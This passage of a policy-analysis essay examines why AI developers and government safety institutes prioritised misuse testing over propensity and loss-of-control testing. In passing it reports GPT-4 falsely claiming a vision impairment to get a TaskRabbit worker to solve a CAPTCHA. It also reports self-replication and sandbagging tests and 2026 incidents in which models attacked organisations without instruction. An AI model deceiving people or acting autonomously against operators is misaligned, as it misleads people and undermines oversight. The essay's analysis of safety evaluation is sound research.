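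OpenAI chose these areas partly because earlier models had shown similar problems and partly because users were becoming interested in them. It also acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. This suggests that testers' existing interests also influence which risks get tested.

Ease of measurement affected OpenAI's methods more than its choice of subjects. OpenAI automated its tests for hate speech, advice on self-harm and illicit advice, but used human testers for questions about weapons. Those testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research.

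OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, using tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, and found it ineffective. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

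The story spread widely, and anyone could understand it. If legibility were a strong influence on companies, OpenAI might have made deception a testing priority that year. But OpenAI's statement for the UK's AI summit in autumn 2023 listed cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomous replication as the risks it planned to track. In December, Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, gave US senators much the same list, calling the four subjects priority catastrophic risks, and described a separate effort to look for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI treated models' behaviour as a subject for research rather than something to check before each release. It had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to research on aligning superintelligent AI.

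OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires a risk to be measurable before the company will formally track it. The risk must also be plausible, severe, new and either instantaneous or irreversible. Sandbagging, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards did not yet qualify and became research categories instead. This is the most direct evidence that measurability affects a company's priorities, but measurability is only one of the five criteria. Nuclear and radiological risks also failed to qualify, although they are clearly severe.

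Anthropic had started red-teaming its model on biology by early 2023. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing the model. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told senators that his biosecurity consultancy had been helping leading developers with red-teaming, evaluations and controlled experiments since February. The White House announced its voluntary commitments only in July, so neither those commitments nor a government institute can explain why the companies started this work.

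Testing models on biology also took a lot of work. Anthropic estimated that experts would need at least 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in a single subject. It already had tests of tendencies that took much less work. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) cites earlier Anthropic research in which a language model wrote 154 sets of test questions, some about flattering users or wanting more resources. Those questions measured what a model said it would do, which is weak evidence of what it would actually do.

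The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from September 2023, is even harder to reconcile with the measurability explanation. For self-replication, Anthropic (2023) already had a list of tasks, and a 50% success rate would trigger stronger protections. For biological weapons, it was still developing its tests, which it called "fundamentally difficult", and experts disagreed about what an attacker would do. Yet Anthropic made biology its first area of effort for misuse and included the risk in the framework before its tests were finished.

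### Misuse as the nearer or graver danger

A plainer explanation is that companies tested for misuse first because they thought it was the nearer or graver danger. Amodei made this argument to the Senate in July 2023, sorting risks by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, he said. Large-scale misuse, particularly of biology, might become possible in two to three years, and he placed loss of control over highly autonomous systems later still. He concluded that misuse should have top priority in testing because of its "mix of imminence and severity".

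Anthropic's later results gave this argument some support. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training, so it released the model with extra protections in May 2025, just before Amodei's window of two to three years opened.

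Anthropic also gave two reasons for worrying more about biology than about other kinds of misuse. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment have become cheaper and easier to get. Neither reason depends on how easily anyone can test a model.

The evidence from laboratories was much weaker when companies made biology a priority. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work and found no sign that its model helped. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reports that even the best plan by a novice using its newest model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The larger trial with 153 people was inconclusive. A company can reasonably prepare for an unlikely catastrophe on evidence like this, and Anthropic described the danger as low-probability and high-impact. But then the argument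 depends mostly on severity, and loss of control could be at least as severe.

Amodei's timeline made bias the nearest risk, yet he did not give it top priority. Nearness therefore has to be combined with severity to explain his priorities, and without a rule for weighing the two, the explanation can fit almost any ranking.

Amodei's timeline was also partly wrong. He described the long-term risks as abstract and distant, but three years later, in July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations without being instructed to. Although the damage was far smaller than he had in mind, autonomous models were misbehaving by about the end of the period he gave for biological misuse. His forecast can still explain the original priorities, since people act on the forecasts they have, but its error weakens the case for keeping them.

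Beliefs about danger are also hard to separate from measurement and legibility. Anthropic put biological risk two to three years away after its experts had spent 150 hours on it, and 150 hours on deception might have made deception seem closer too. Amodei's reasons were partly about legibility. He told senators that long-term risks were hard to approach "from a policy perspective" because they were abstract and distant, and suggested tackling nearer risks as practice.

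### AISI and CAISI

In 2024 the two institutes were fairly similar. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reported that AISI had tested 16 models by November, with tests covering cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. AISI had also run several joint exercises with its American counterpart, and neither institute had published a propensity test. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and gave them a narrower focus on security.

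The work of AISI and CAISI then diverged. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models in total and describes its new remit as clearer and more focused. That year AISI expanded its alignment tests, built its self-replication benchmark and experimented with ways to detect sandbagging. CAISI's published tests concentrated on Chinese models.

Funding is the obvious alternative explanation to mandate. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. Counting the loan money, Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding gap is wider in the Associated Press's figures, which leave out the loan.

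In the constructed example, the formula still recommends an 80/20 split when the budget is cut to a sixth, or about 17 days. The 20% for propensity testing is then little more than three days, but a single propensity result takes 20 days. A tester with a small budget might therefore produce no propensity results, even if it had the same priorities and methods as one with a large budget.

CAISI had expertise, though. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026, Paul Christiano, had advised Anthropic on its self-replication tests in 2023 and once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. CAISI also found the staff to test Chinese models on mathematics and software engineering, so it had at least some capacity to work on more than the most urgent dangers, and it used that capacity on a subject named in its remit.

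An estimate of what CAISI would do with more money also supports the mandate explanation. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to complete the tasks officials had given it. IFP's example evaluations cover weapons, hacking, backdoors in foreign models, Chinese propaganda and resistance to attack. It also mentioned research on controlling AI, but none of its examples tests whether an American model would act against its operators. A fully funded CAISI could therefore complete its official tasks without much propensity testing.

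Instability may also have contributed. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and according to the Associated Press his replacement lasted only a few months. Propensity tests take months to develop, which makes them risky for an institute whose leaders and tasks may change before the results arrive.

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either institute. If legal defensibility drove testers towards misuse, the AI Office should focus on misuse the most. Yet its first inquiry into named companies is about models that acted without instructions, although that inquiry began with real incidents rather than test results.

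### Five subjects compared

The explanations also make different predictions about individual subjects. In the table below, "good" means an explanation accounts for most of how testers have treated the subject, "partial" means it accounts for some of it, and "poor" means it accounts for little or predicts the opposite. The ratings are judgements based on AISI's and CAISI's published work and what is known about companies' testing.

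| Explanation | Biology | Cyber | Bias | Self-replication | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Partial | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| Mandate | Partial | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Classified expertise | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Legibility | Good | Good | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Legal defensibility | Poor | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor |
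| Nearer or graver danger | Good | Good | Partial | Good | Partial |

Cyber is the least useful subject for choosing between explanations, since even a large increase in cyber testing would fit most of the rows.

Bias is a more informative case. Measurability, legibility and legal defensibility all suggest that AISI would keep testing for it, but ministers removed it from AISI's work. Classified expertise is rated "partial" because governments have no secret knowledge about bias, which fits the removal but not AISI's initial decision to test for it. The danger explanation accounts for the removal only if the severity of a harm counts for more than its nearness.

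Self-replication helps distinguish measurability from danger as explanations. Testers had tasks for it in 2023, yet by 2026 it was getting much less published attention than hacking. AISI thought models were unlikely to manage it in real conditions, which is a reason to treat it as less pressing. Mandate explains the pattern less well. The Trump administration dropped system autonomy from CAISI's list, and CAISI has published no tests of it, but AISI had the subject in its scope all along and still published little.

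For biology, mandate is rated only "partial" because companies started testing before governments told anyone to. Measurability is also rated "partial" because question sets were easy to produce but laboratory results were not.

No explanation rates higher than "partial" on propensity, because AISI and CAISI treated it very differently. Better tools could explain when AISI ran its first test, but not why CAISI has run none. Remit and budget could explain CAISI's record, but AISI's output grew while its remit hardly changed. A growing danger should have affected both institutes, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. At least two explanations are needed to account for both records.

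The danger explanation has the best ratings overall, but the comparison unfairly favors it because it can account for hacking tests by how near the danger is and biology tests by how severe it is, while the measurability explanation has only one factor to use for both. The danger explanation's ratings would mean more if testers had written down their estimates of each danger before choosing what to test.

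### How the explanations feed one another

Each explanation can strengthen the others, although the table treats them as rivals. Mandates fund the tests and software that make a risk measurable. The results then make the risk legible to officials, who write it into the next mandate.

Biology was an early case of companies and government influencing each other's testing, and companies moved first. Anthropic briefed US officials on its 2023 findings, and Amodei asked Congress to give misuse top priority and to put NIST in charge of overseeing the tests. The US institute opened inside NIST within months, and its instructions included biology in both 2024 and 2025. By September 2025 Anthropic was crediting CAISI and AISI with helping its own work on biological risk. Many others made the same arguments as Amodei, so it is impossible to say how much his testimony mattered. Evidence from either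 year alone would be misleading, because companies appear to have chosen the subject if we look only at 2023, and government if we look only at the 2025 remit.

Earlier choices about what to test also persist because tests can be reused. IFP expects that most of CAISI's early technical work would go into building evaluations, which could then run for years without major updates. Running an existing test on the next model costs little, so the subjects that officials funded first stay cheap to test.

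Loss of control has gone through a similar loop in Britain, more quickly. AISI had money for its cyber tests and simulation software because of its mandate. In summer 2026 the cyber tests produced unplanned evidence of misbehaviour that ministers could easily understand. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million and set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The same budget included £165 million for AI and biosecurity, about four times the new unit's funding. A familiar misuse risk could still attract more money, although the biosecurity programme is not mainly for testing models.

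AISI then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI and set up a cabinet committee on the subject. He also gave AISI the task of publishing details of new international standards, so AISI's work had helped to change its own instructions.

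A misuse incident also contributed. Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The commentator Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and AISI's letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI. If so, the legibility of a misuse incident helped to put the control of AI itself at the top of the government's agenda.

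The loop can also keep a subject from being tested. When the US government dropped system autonomy from CAISI's list, CAISI had less reason to build tests for it. Without tests, CAISI had no results to show officials, who then had less reason to restore the subject. Companies' own incidents eventually brought system autonomy back to officials' attention.

Because of this kind of feedback, the explanations can't each be given a fixed share of the credit. In the constructed example, if an incident doubles the weight officials give propensity and the work needed for a result falls from 20 days to 10, propensity's share rises from 20% to 67%, a gain of 47 percentage points. The reduction in work accounts for 13 of those points if it happens first, but 17 if the weight changes first. Under a misuse-only mandate it would account for none, because the tester could not use the quicker test.

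Attribution is harder if one change caused the other. Suppose officials paid for better tools because of the incident. All 47 points would then trace back to the incident, even though lower costs produced some of them. A researcher with data only on costs and tests would see propensity tests becoming cheaper and more common, and would attribute the increase to measurability.

A change that affected only one factor would provide better evidence. The release of free propensity-testing software in October 2025 came close. It lowered the cost for both AISI and CAISI, but only AISI published tests afterwards. American funding may soon provide another case. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, about what IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would need. If CAISI receives the money, keeps its current remit and resumes publishing, but still produces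 nothing on propensity, lack of money will be a much less convincing explanation.
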